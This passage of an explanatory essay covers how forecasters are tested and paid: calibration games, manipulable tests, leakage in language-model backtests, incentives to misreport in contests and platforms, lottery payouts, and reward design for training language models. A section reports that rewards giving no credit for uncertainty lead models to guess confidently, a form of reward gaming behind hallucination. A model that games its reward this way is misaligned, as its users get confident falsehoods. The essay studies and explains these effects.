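The paradox depends on having some nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 0.1 and 0.4, better forecasters were again more likely to win, though less reliably than one might guess. His contestants also made independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Evidence suggests that real tournaments find some skill. Aldous quotes a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on a forecasting programme that put each year's best performers together in elite teams. These "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of new questions. If their first-year scores had been mostly luck, their later scores should have fallen back toward the average. Testing winners on new questions is the right way to check for skill, but working in elite teams may have helped these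 forecasters, so their later accuracy doesn't measure how much skill they began with.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

So far the firm has compared forecasters with one another. It could instead test a single forecaster by checking her reports against what happened. Calibration is an obvious test, since someone who knows the true chance of rain each day will be calibrated in the long run.

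Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved, in a paper written in 1991 and published in 1998, that even someone who knows nothing about the weather can make calibrated forecasts, whatever the weather turns out to be. Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

Hart's own proof, which he found in 1995, treats forecasting as a game. A rainmaker decides each day whether it will rain, possibly at random, and tries to make the forecaster badly calibrated. Both can remember all past weather and forecasts, but neither sees the other's choice for the day before choosing. Whatever the rainmaker's plan, a forecaster who knew it could announce the chance of rain it implied each day, rounded to one of a few fixed values. Over many days, the frequency of rain on the days she announced each value would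 settle close to that value.

John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 makes this much stronger. In a finite game where players may choose at random, if one player can secure a certain average result whenever she knows the opponent's strategy, she also has a single randomised strategy that secures the same result whatever the opponent does. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 10 percentage points, and 8,000 days for 5.

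The forecaster has to randomise, because a rainmaker who could predict her forecasts exactly would make it rain whenever she put the chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Her forecasts would then always be off by at least 50 points.

Calibration is a weak test, since a forecaster can pass it by reporting the overall frequency of rain every day. The firm could demand more, such as calibration on odd days or on days after rain. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that such additions don't solve the problem. If a pass-or-fail test is based on the forecasts and the outcomes, and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can be just as likely to pass it, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs.

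The argument again uses a game, here between the forecaster and nature. If she knew the probabilities nature was using, she could report them and would probably pass, because the test rarely fails a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. She therefore has a good reply to each of nature's strategies, and a more general minimax theorem gives her one randomised strategy that works against them all. A one-day test shows the tester's difficulty. He can hardly fail anyone, since any forecast might be the true probability. He might fail people who say 5% or less when it rains, or 95% or more when it doesn't, but a forecaster who always says 50% would never fail. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, add that keeping the test secret doesn't help much. A forecaster who doesn't know which good test she faces can treat it as a random mixture of good tests, and that mixture is itself a good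 test.

Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem either. An average logarithmic loss of 0.6 is excellent if every day is close to a coin flip and poor if the weather is easy to predict. To set a passing score, the tester would need to know in advance how much of the uncertainty is irreducible.

### How a test can escape

Researchers have found several ways around the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) require the expert to supply a complete theory at the start instead of a forecast each day. The theory gives a probability for every day after every possible history, so the tester can also use predictions about histories that never occur. For each theory, the test selects a set of infinite sequences of outcomes. The set has zero probability under the theory, but any finite sequence could still be the beginning of one in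 the set. The theory fails if the actual sequence is in this set. A true theory passes with probability one, while for any method of picking a theory at random, there are sequences on which the chosen theory is certain to fail.

With such a test, a firm can in principle write a contract that only real experts accept. Suppose an expert gains 1 unit for submitting a theory and loses 10 if it fails, using a version of the test that rejects theories in finite time and fails true ones at most 5% of the time. An informed expert expects at least 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so she signs. An ignorant expert who judges contracts by their worst case declines, because her theory is nearly certain to fail on some sequences. If ignorant experts could pass the test, she would also expect at least 0.5 and sign.

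Olszewski and Sandroni don't recommend using the test with any confidence. They claim only that an ignorant expert can fail it, not that she is likely to. A less pessimistic impostor might sign anyway, and Foster and Vohra note that catching her could take an extremely long time.

A test can also exploit limits on computing power, because the strategy that would let an ignorant forecaster pass may be impossible to calculate. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test in which the outcomes can spell out a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if the correct factors appear and she had not given them a high probability. To pass without knowledge, she would have to factor large numbers quickly, which most computer scientists believe is infeasible. Another approach is to restrict the kinds of process that could generate the outcomes. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues assume that a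 forecaster can learn the process from data, and that she will eventually know enough for new data to make little difference to her long-range predictions. They then require her to name the date by which she will reach that point.

For most organisations, the practical solution is to test more than one forecaster. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that can identify, within a fixed time, which of two experts is informed, and that needs only the forecasts they actually make. It works only if one of them is informed, because one will come out ahead even if both are ignorant.

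### Testing language models on the past

Developers who test language models as forecasters face all of these problems too. Waiting for real events takes months, so researchers usually run *backtests*, which ask a model about past events it supposedly knows nothing about. A backtest can produce thousands of results in a day, but it adds another problem, because the answers can leak to the model.

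Some backtest questions leak their answers because a model can deduce the answer from the fact that the question was included. A researcher testing a model in 2025 might include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" because the answer is already known. By 2025 it could be known only if it was yes, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest can answer correctly without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one 2024 dataset and at least 10% of those in another from 2025.

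Questions that a language model writes from old news articles can be worse, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would ask beforehand. To test how much such wording reveals the answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It got up to 80% right on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions from two public forecasting sites, balanced so that guessing would get 50%, a similar model got only 55% and 59%.

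Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the virology institute that became famous in 2020 featured prominently. The pages may have been old, but the ranking seemed to reflect what people had learned since. Models' official cutoff dates are unreliable too. In 2024, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping once the prompt gave it a later cutoff. That might have been a good guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. Using only events after the model's release is safer but leaves fewer questions.

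Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish *feature leakage*, where the evidence given to the model contains later information, from *parametric leakage*, where the model learned the outcomes in training. They also cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found large gaps in reporting. Some omitted details of the software around the model, and none of the eight papers on agents reported what it cost to run them. Xu and colleagues chose not to build a leaderboard across papers, which seems right because a difference between two scores could come from leakage, different questions or more computing power as well as forecasting skill.

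A large dataset may also contain less evidence than its size suggests. In one version of ForecastBench, a benchmark that researchers update with new questions, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates, so a surge in fighting across a region can settle many of them at once. Errors in recording outcomes also distort scores. If 2% of yes-or-no outcomes are mislabeled and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who knows every true probability gets a better logarithmic score by keeping all forecasts between about 4% and 96%.

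Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that any published claim about model forecasters is overstated. They show that leakage could have produced such results, and a high score on a leaky test is weak evidence of skill. They propose measuring how much a model improves on the human crowd's forecast, and openly giving the model past crowd forecasts. This subtracts a shared baseline, in line with Holmström's principle, so a model gains nothing by copying the crowd.

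Live tests on unresolved questions prevent most leaks, but they are slow. If two models' probabilities typically differ by 0.1 and their average Brier losses differ by 0.005, then by MacKay's limit that gap can take up to 1,600 independent questions to reach two standard errors. At 200 new questions a month, collecting that many would take eight months, and by then the developers may have replaced both models.

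## Why do forecasting contests and platforms pay for dishonest probabilities?

Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty when forecasters compete to finish first, but organisers have sensible reasons to run contests anyway. Witkowski and colleagues point out that one large payment costs less to administer than many small ones, and that without a $1 million prize, Netflix would probably have drawn far less attention to its search for a better way to predict film ratings.

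### Prizes for finishing first

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast a single event, and whoever has the lower Brier loss wins a prize. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects Ben to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, so her chance rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier loss worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18.

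This example comes from Witkowski and colleagues, who build on a 2007 paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler. In that paper, two forecasters each want a good proper score and a bonus for beating the other. The bonus typically leads them to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Some contestants deliberately submit probabilities they don't believe. Kaggle, a company that runs data-science contests, holds one each year on the American college basketball championship. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". This is bad for an organiser who wants good forecasts, because the winning entry isn't the contestant's best estimate and part of the work behind it went into studying rivals.

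Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the organiser, though. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that, in one model of how forecasters share information, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts can make good use of honest reports.

When forecasters predict a number rather than a probability, the distortion that most improves their chance of winning may be small. Suppose three people predict a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest wins. If all three say 0.5, each has a one-third chance of winning. If one of them says 0.49 instead, she wins whenever the number falls below 0.495, which is almost half the time.

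Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much a perfect forecaster, one who knew the true distribution behind every question, could gain by distorting her forecasts. She competed against 30 others on five questions about quantities, under the scoring formula that Metaculus, another public forecasting site, used at the time. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much more than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The optimizer's curse probably inflates these gains a little, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best.

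They also simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions. Five skilled forecasters each picked the question they thought closest to 50% and randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100%. These gamblers reached the top five most often, followed by unskilled forecasters, and skilled forecasters who reported honestly came last. Aldous found that luck alone can put mediocre forecasters ahead of excellent ones, and in this simulation excellent forecasters could improve their chances of a top-five finish by gambling on one question.

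### Whether more questions restore honesty

Longer contests can still reward distorted probabilities. In the simulations, the gain from distorting the forecast on one question was much smaller with about ten questions than with five. But Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a contest with 30 questions and 100 participants, where a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while participants whose forecasts were slightly off centre did so about 15% of the time.

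Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that even an unlimited number of questions doesn't guarantee honesty. In their main example, the best forecaster in the contest misreports by moving her probabilities toward 50%.

Suppose that on each of 12 questions, Ann knows which result has a 70% chance, while Ben knows nothing and always says 50%. If Ann reports 70%, she beats Ben only if more than 60% of the results she favors happen, which means at least 8 of the 12. If she reports 60%, she needs more than 55%, so 7 are enough. Reporting 60% instead of the 70% she believes raises her chance of beating Ben from 72% to 88%. Similarly, a basketball team that is ahead late in a game may run down the clock, giving up some points to reduce the chance of an upset.

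With 1,200 questions, honesty is still not Ann's best strategy, because she wins in more cases if she hedges. These extra cases are so rare, though, that she would almost certainly beat Ben either way. Adding questions reduces what she gains by hedging, but it doesn't bring the forecasts that give her the best chance of winning any closer to her beliefs. An organiser who only wants to pick the best forecaster may not mind, and Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the best forecaster will get the top score in a long enough contest. But an organiser who wants to use the probabilities could get 60% from someone who believes 70%.

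According to the paper, forecasters have less reason to misreport in close contests. If two forecasters each think they have a roughly 20% to 80% chance of winning, and neither can predict the other's reports well, then each one's chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with her score, so maximising her chance of winning is nearly the same as maximising her score. The paper's limit on how far reports can stray from honesty is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many questions. But a longer contest is less likely to stay close, because it tends to show which forecaster is better.

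Monroe and colleagues expect the result to weaken with more than two contestants, because each then has to beat the best of the others and has more reason to gamble. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind, but contestants would then also learn less about how well they are doing.

### Paying by lottery

No contest that picks its winner without any randomness can make honesty strictly the best choice. Suppose Ann is forecasting one yes-or-no event and her rivals have already chosen their reports. Any probability she reports has one of four results: she wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. She can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must have the same result and give her the same chance of winning. If she believes one of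 these, she loses nothing by reporting another. More events create more possible results, but still a finite number. Witkowski and colleagues prove this in general, and conclude that a contest that makes honesty strictly best has to choose its winner partly at random.

A random draw can still reward dishonest reports if each contestant's chance of winning equals her share of the total score. Suppose scores equal one minus the Brier loss, and Ann honestly reports 80% while Ben reports 90%. They earn 0.96 and 0.99 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.19 if it doesn't. Because the total is much smaller in the second case, each point of score adds more to Ann's chance of winning, so she does best by lowering her report to about 72%.

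Subtraction avoids this problem. The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, adapts a payment rule that Kilgour and Gerchak published in 2004. With n contestants, it gives each one a winning chance of

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

Every contestant starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls according to how her score compares with the others'. The chances always add up to one, because whatever one contestant gains, the others lose. Ann can't affect the other contestants' scores, so she can raise her chance only by raising her own expected score, which is highest under a proper rule when she reports her true belief. If she reports her true belief of 80%, her chance is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't, or 50.5% on average by her own beliefs. If she reports 95%, her average chance falls to 49.4%.

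With several questions, ELF averages these chances, which is the same as picking one question at random and running the lottery on it. Honesty is the best choice even if the questions share a cause. The logarithmic rule won't work here because scores must lie between 0 and 1, and its unlimited penalties would require negative chances of winning.

When a contest rewards honesty, the prize often goes to a worse forecaster. If the event has an 80% chance, Ann is exactly right and Ben is off by 10 points, yet she wins only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two contestants and one event, no other contest that makes honesty strictly the best strategy can do better, as long as it treats the contestants alike, changes smoothly with their reports, and always gives the more accurate one the better chance. In larger contests with n people, no one's chance of winning can exceed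 2/n, so among ten people, even someone who gets everything right while everybody else gets everything wrong will win only 20% of the time.

A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A contestant maximises her chance of winning each lottery by reporting honestly, and one more win can only help her overall. The organiser must not draw any winners until all forecasts are in, since contestants who knew the standings would have a reason to gamble again. The method also assumes that contestants treat the questions as independent, so questions that all depend on one election could bring back the incentive to misreport.

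The probability that I-ELF picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but it can rise very slowly. Suppose 100 people enter, and the best forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.05 below everyone else's. She has about a 1.05% chance of winning each question's lottery, compared with 1% for each of the others. After 1,000 questions, she can expect 10.5 wins, compared with 10 for each rival, so luck will usually put someone else on top. Her expected lead over any one rival doesn't reach two standard errors until about 330,000 questions.

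Rafael Frongillo and colleagues proposed a faster method in 2021, which Monroe and colleagues call Soft Max. A single lottery at the end picks the winner, and each contestant's chance is proportional to e^(η × total score), where the organiser chooses η. If η is 0.1, the best forecaster's 50-point lead after 1,000 questions makes her about 148 times as likely to win as any one rival, which gives her a 60% chance against all 99. Honest reporting is only approximately the best strategy under this method. A contestant with a small chance of winning who believes an event is 70% likely would do best to report about 71%. A larger η favours the leader more strongly but brings back the incentives of an ordinary contest. Monroe and colleagues suggest dropping the lowest scorers before the draw, which would let the organiser use a larger η.

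Lotteries only help if contestants mainly want the prize. Sempere and Lawsen warn that someone who cares more about being known as the top scorer will still gamble. Organisers could keep the winners' names secret, but they might have to offer more money to make up for the lost prestige. A lottery that gives good forecasters only slightly better odds also gives them little reason to work hard. These drawbacks may explain why, as Monroe and colleagues note, few organisers have adopted such lotteries.

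### Counting early results too heavily

A faulty scoring formula may give even a forecaster who only wants a good score a reason to lie. Sempere and Lawsen found such a fault in 2021 on Good Judgment Open and related sites. They averaged a forecaster's daily Brier losses and multiplied the average by her participation rate, the share of days on which she had a forecast in place. But when a question ended early, the sites counted only the days up to that point. If a question was due to run for a year and ended after two weeks, a forecaster who had a forecast in place from the first day had a participation rate of 100% instead of about 4%.

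Suppose a minister has a 10% chance of resigning at the end of the second week, and will otherwise certainly stay for the rest of the year. Ann reports r for two weeks. If he resigns, the question closes and her loss is (1 − r)² at full weight. If he stays, she reports 0 from then on, and her first two weeks count for only 2/52 of the total. Her expected loss is

0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

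Ann's expected loss is lowest when 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.0346 × r, which gives r = 0.1/0.1346, or about 74%. Her expected loss is 0.081 if she honestly reports 10% and 0.026 if she reports 74%. She can therefore cut her expected loss by about two-thirds by claiming that an unlikely event will probably happen.

In general, if the event has probability p and could only happen after a fraction f of the full period, the best early report is p/(p + (1 − p)f). For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, this is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, which seems to be an arithmetic slip. They point out that a question about nuclear war at the start of the Cuban missile crisis would have had this structure.

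Forecasts on the site were sometimes consistent with this incentive. On a question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand by April 2021, the early forecasts were much higher than Sempere and Lawsen thought reasonable. They don't think anyone planned it, and one question is weak evidence, because the crowd may just have overestimated his risk of losing office.

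Keeping the weights fixed solves this problem. If a question ends 4% of the way through its planned period, the forecaster's loss should get a weight of 4%. Both terms in Ann's formula then have the factor 2/52, so her best report is 10% again. The drawback is that people who are right early get surprisingly small scores. So many new users asked Metaculus about this that the site added an explanation to its help page.

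The faulty formula may also have affected research on forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament, improved its combined forecasts by *extremizing* them (moving them closer to 0% or 100%). Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's planned period and can't happen afterwards. Under the faulty rule, a forecaster does better by reporting 75% (an expected loss of 0.150) than 60% (0.168). Under the ordinary Brier loss, 75% is worse (0.263 against 0.240). Some of the apparent benefit of extremizing might therefore have come from the formula. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was small, and the project's lead over other teams was too large for this to explain.

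Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it with the agency running the tournament, but the other participants voted against changing the rule. It also said the in-house platform used by its superforecasters has a proper scoring rule. That answers the concern about forecasts made there, but people can first attract the company's attention by scoring well on the public site.

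Fixed weights don't help with impatience. On CSET-Foretell, a site for questions about technology and security, a top forecaster commented on a question about whether the US government would sue certain large technology companies. He wrote that he would get many points if it did, but that a negative answer would come only years later, when he would probably no longer care about his score.

### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

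Suppose a platform ranks people by their average Brier loss, and Ann's average is 0.16. She should skip every question where the true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected loss would be above 0.16. Any report between 40% and 60% will raise her average whatever the outcome.

Subtracting the crowd's loss solves only part of the problem. Suppose Ann beats the crowd by 0.05 on average, and the crowd gives 5% to something she knows is impossible. If she reports 0%, she beats the crowd by only 0.0025, so her average falls. Adding up the differences instead of averaging them removes this penalty, because any improvement then raises the total.

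But total scores reward people for answering every question, including those they know nothing about. Suppose one forecaster says 40% and another says 80%. A newcomer who reports the average, 60%, has a loss of 0.16 if the event happens, while the other two average 0.20. If it doesn't happen, she loses 0.36 and they average 0.40. Either way, her loss is 0.04 lower than their average. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast can never do worse than the average forecaster. Lawsen, who was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought someone could reach the top 100 in a few months just by copying the crowd. Copying also makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news, since people who copy hundreds of forecasts rarely go back to update them.

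Organisers could require everyone to answer every question, but specialists would then have to forecast on subjects they know little about. Or they could assign the crowd's forecast to anyone who skips a question, so that copying it by hand gains nothing, but this would give less credit to whoever forecasts first, before there is a crowd forecast to beat. Metaculus often hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens. This prevents copying in the meantime, but it also keeps the forecast from anyone who wants to use it.

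### Keeping secrets and opening extra accounts

When people compete on accuracy, a forecaster who explains her reasoning helps her rivals, and she might even gain by publishing false information. Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus's top ten forecasters had each commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with most at 16% or less. One top-ten forecaster told them he had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising he was better off not sharing.

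An organiser can encourage sharing by paying each person for the accuracy of the combined forecast as well as her own. Ann then gains when her comment improves Ben's forecast. This works if she receives her score directly as money, but not if the scores only decide how to divide a fixed prize, because helping Ben would then reduce her share. With direct payment, however, the organiser can't know in advance how much the contest will cost, which makes it hard to persuade funders to support it. Paying a whole team for its joint accuracy also encourages its members to share with each other, but not with other teams.

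Separate prizes for comments are easier to budget. The 2025 contest that Metaculus ran with RAND, a research institute, set aside $7,000 for accuracy and $3,000 for commentary (Metaculus, 2025). RAND's published results show a top accuracy prize of $927 and a top commentary prize of $1,600, so a commentator could win more than the most accurate forecaster. But someone has to judge the comments, and people may start writing to please the judges. To avoid this, Sempere and Lawsen planned to test having a useful comment multiply its writer's score on the question. A helpful-sounding comment attached to a bad forecast would then earn little.

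Forecasters can exploit relative scoring more directly by opening extra accounts. Suppose Ann and nine others all have an average loss of 0.20. Ann opens ten more accounts, and on each question has five of them report 0% and five report 100%. These ten accounts have an average loss of 0.50 whatever happens, which raises the average across all accounts except her original one to 0.36 and puts her 0.16 ahead of that average. Her nine rivals gain just as much if they answered the same questions, so the trick works best on questions that few others have chosen. Comparing Ann with the median forecaster would defeat this version of the trick, because adding equal numbers of accounts at the two extremes doesn't move the median.

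A forecaster can also gain from duplicate accounts that submit accurate forecasts. Under ELF, every account starts with an equal chance of winning, so a second account nearly doubles Ann's chance in a large contest. Metaculus disqualifies people who enter a competition more than once and bans teams unless a contest allows them. The organiser has to check identities, and the ban on teams keeps honest colleagues from working together.

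### How platforms score and pay in 2025 and 2026

Good Judgment Open and Metaculus have both published newer rules than the ones available in 2021, and they now differ more from each other.

According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, a forecaster's result on each question is the difference between her average daily Brier loss and the crowd's median loss, multiplied by her participation rate. To rank people within a set of questions, the site adds up their results and counts a skipped question as 0, which removes the reason to skip questions that offer only a small gain. Copying the median forecast on a yes-or-no question also earns about 0, no better than skipping it.

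Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline still generally close as soon as it happens. The FAQ defines the participation rate as the share of "possible days" with an active forecast, but doesn't specify whether those days run to the planned deadline or stop when the question closes. If they stop when the question closes, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% could still do best by reporting 74%.

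Metaculus uses fixed weights, and its *Scores FAQ* explains that when a question ends early, the remaining days count as zeros in the forecaster's average. Its tournaments use the *peer score*, which is 100 times a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average of everyone else's, where higher scores are better. Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked people by their total peer score, and each person with a positive total gets a share of the prize money proportional to the square of that total.

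Squaring the total was a compromise. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, reports that when prizes were proportional to the total, the money was spread too thinly to reward excellence. The old exponential formula gave too much of it to the top forecasters. When Metaculus applied the rules to past tournaments, the best forecaster received 41% of the money on average under the old formula and 21% under the new one.

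The table starts from an example in Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, where three forecasters with positive totals share $1,000. The last column applies a newer rule, under which tournaments ending after 1 June 2025 pay no prize below $50 and give that money to people with higher scores. This column assumes that those people divide the money in proportion to their squared totals.

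| Total peer score | Pay proportional to total | Pay proportional to square | Square, with $50 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $571 | $762 | $800 |
| 600 | $286 | $190 | $200 |
| 300 | $143 | $48 | $0 |

Both the square and the minimum give forecasters some reason to gamble. A gain raises the square by more than an equal loss lowers it, and a total below zero counts as zero. Suppose Ann has one question left. She believes 70%, everyone else says 60%, and the other contestants' claims on the prize money are large and fixed. If her total so far is 1,200, her best report is about 71%, close to her belief. If her total is only 100, her best report is 99.9%, the highest that Metaculus accepts. Reporting 99.9% instead of 70% raises the expected square of her total from about 10,800 to about 16,000.

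Metaculus claims only that the method is "essentially proper" in a tournament with enough independent questions, and the arithmetic supports that for someone with a large total. Metaculus also gives less weight to closely related questions in the same tournament. The claim is less convincing for short contests and for people with small totals, and the advice to always report an honest belief is too simple for them. The $50 minimum makes this worse, because someone on course for $48 has little to lose by misreporting.

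In Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), developers enter automated forecasters, or bots, to compete for $175,000 a year. The main tournament offers about $50,000 every four months, and a smaller one offers $1,000 every two weeks. Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters using *spot* peer scores, which count only the forecast in place at one moment. An early result can't change the weight of a spot score, but a bot gets no credit for updating its forecast after that moment.

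Metaculus allows each user only one prize-eligible bot, so a developer can't enter twenty versions that make different gambles and win a prize with the luckiest. Bots must post their reasoning with each forecast, and developers must share their code or describe how it works. Luck can still decide who gets the larger prizes. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 entrants, none of the top ten bots scored clearly better than the others.

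Other organisers score both people and bots on a single snapshot of their forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), the forecasts in place on 17 January decide the rankings and how $10,000 is divided. Contestants can keep updating for the rest of the year, but those updates count only towards the site's own leaderboards.

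## What does a language model learn when its reward depends on chance?

Forecasters in contests and on platforms decide how to respond to their scores. When a developer trains a language model, the training algorithm uses the score to change the model directly, and it reinforces lucky answers along with good ones. What the model learns from lucky answers depends on how the reward treats wrong answers and how the algorithm processes the reward before updating the model.

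### Guessing on a right-or-wrong test

The simplest reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average however unlikely it is to be right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks first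 on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Training on such a reward can teach a model to guess. Suppose a model answers a question about an obscure person's birthday 16 times, saying "I don't know" 15 times and naming a date once. The algorithm reinforces answers that score above the group's average and suppresses those that score below it. If the date is wrong, all 16 answers score 0 and nothing changes. If it happens to be right, the average is 1/16, which leaves the guess 0.94 above average and each "I don't know" 0.06 below. Training on more questions won't correct this, because lucky guesses make guessing more common and unlucky ones have no effect.

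A penalty for wrong answers supplies the losses. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a chance c of being right, it expects c − k(1 − c) from answering. This is positive only if c is above k/(1 + k). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the developer sets the penalty at

k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure expects to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. In the birthday example, the same penalty would put a wrong guess 2.81 points below the group's average and each "I don't know" 0.19 above it. A randomly guessed date would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

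Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the test's instructions, so that a model can answer freely when errors do little harm and hold back when they do more. The test still can't distinguish a model that is 76% sure from one that is 99% sure, because both should answer and would get the same marks for the same answer.

### Asking for a confidence as well as an answer

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence alongside each answer, and subtract a Brier loss from the mark for correctness. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

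c − (q − c)².

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. Because of the Brier term, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance receives 0.09.

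The mark for correctness is essential. With the Brier term alone, a model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while a sensible answer with an honest 60% would lose 0.24 on average. The logarithmic rule would have this fault even with a 1-point mark for correctness, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an absurd answer.

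This reward doesn't stop a model from guessing, since p² is never negative. But a guess with a 10% chance of being right should now come with a stated confidence of 10%, so a user can ignore the guess.

Damani and colleagues tried the reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. They measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the probabilities a model states and how often its answers are right. A model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time and had an error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it always claimed certainty. A model trained with the Brier term was right 62% of the time and had an error of 0.03.

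A later test of a similar reward on real events gave mixed results. OpenForecaster, a method that Chandak and colleagues published in 2025, gives 2 points for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier loss for the stated confidence. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 52,183 questions generated from news articles. On the 0-to-2 scale for questions with several possible outcomes, the average Brier loss worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on one benchmark and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another. The reward may not have caused the worse result. The model had learned from a fixed set of articles, and when it had to do its own research, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. The method also produces a probability for only one answer, so Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options,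 often six or more.

### Training on events that have happened

An arithmetic problem has the same answer every time, but when a model correctly gives events a 70% chance, about three in ten of them still don't happen. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn from outcomes like these.

They started with an open model of 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. The price of a bet there serves as a probability. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was the Brier loss with the sign reversed. A response without a readable probability got −1, the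 worst possible reward.

Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question once, in date order. They explain that repeating past questions makes a model overfit badly, in effect memorising the outcomes. An event has only one outcome, so a model that sees the same election repeatedly can raise its reward by learning who won, and its forecasts of other elections may get worse.

The test used 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Turtel and colleagues also used another model to flag questions whose headlines revealed later information, and removed those questions. Their most accurate version had trained on a further 100,000 computer-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each event.

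| Forecaster | Average Brier loss | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
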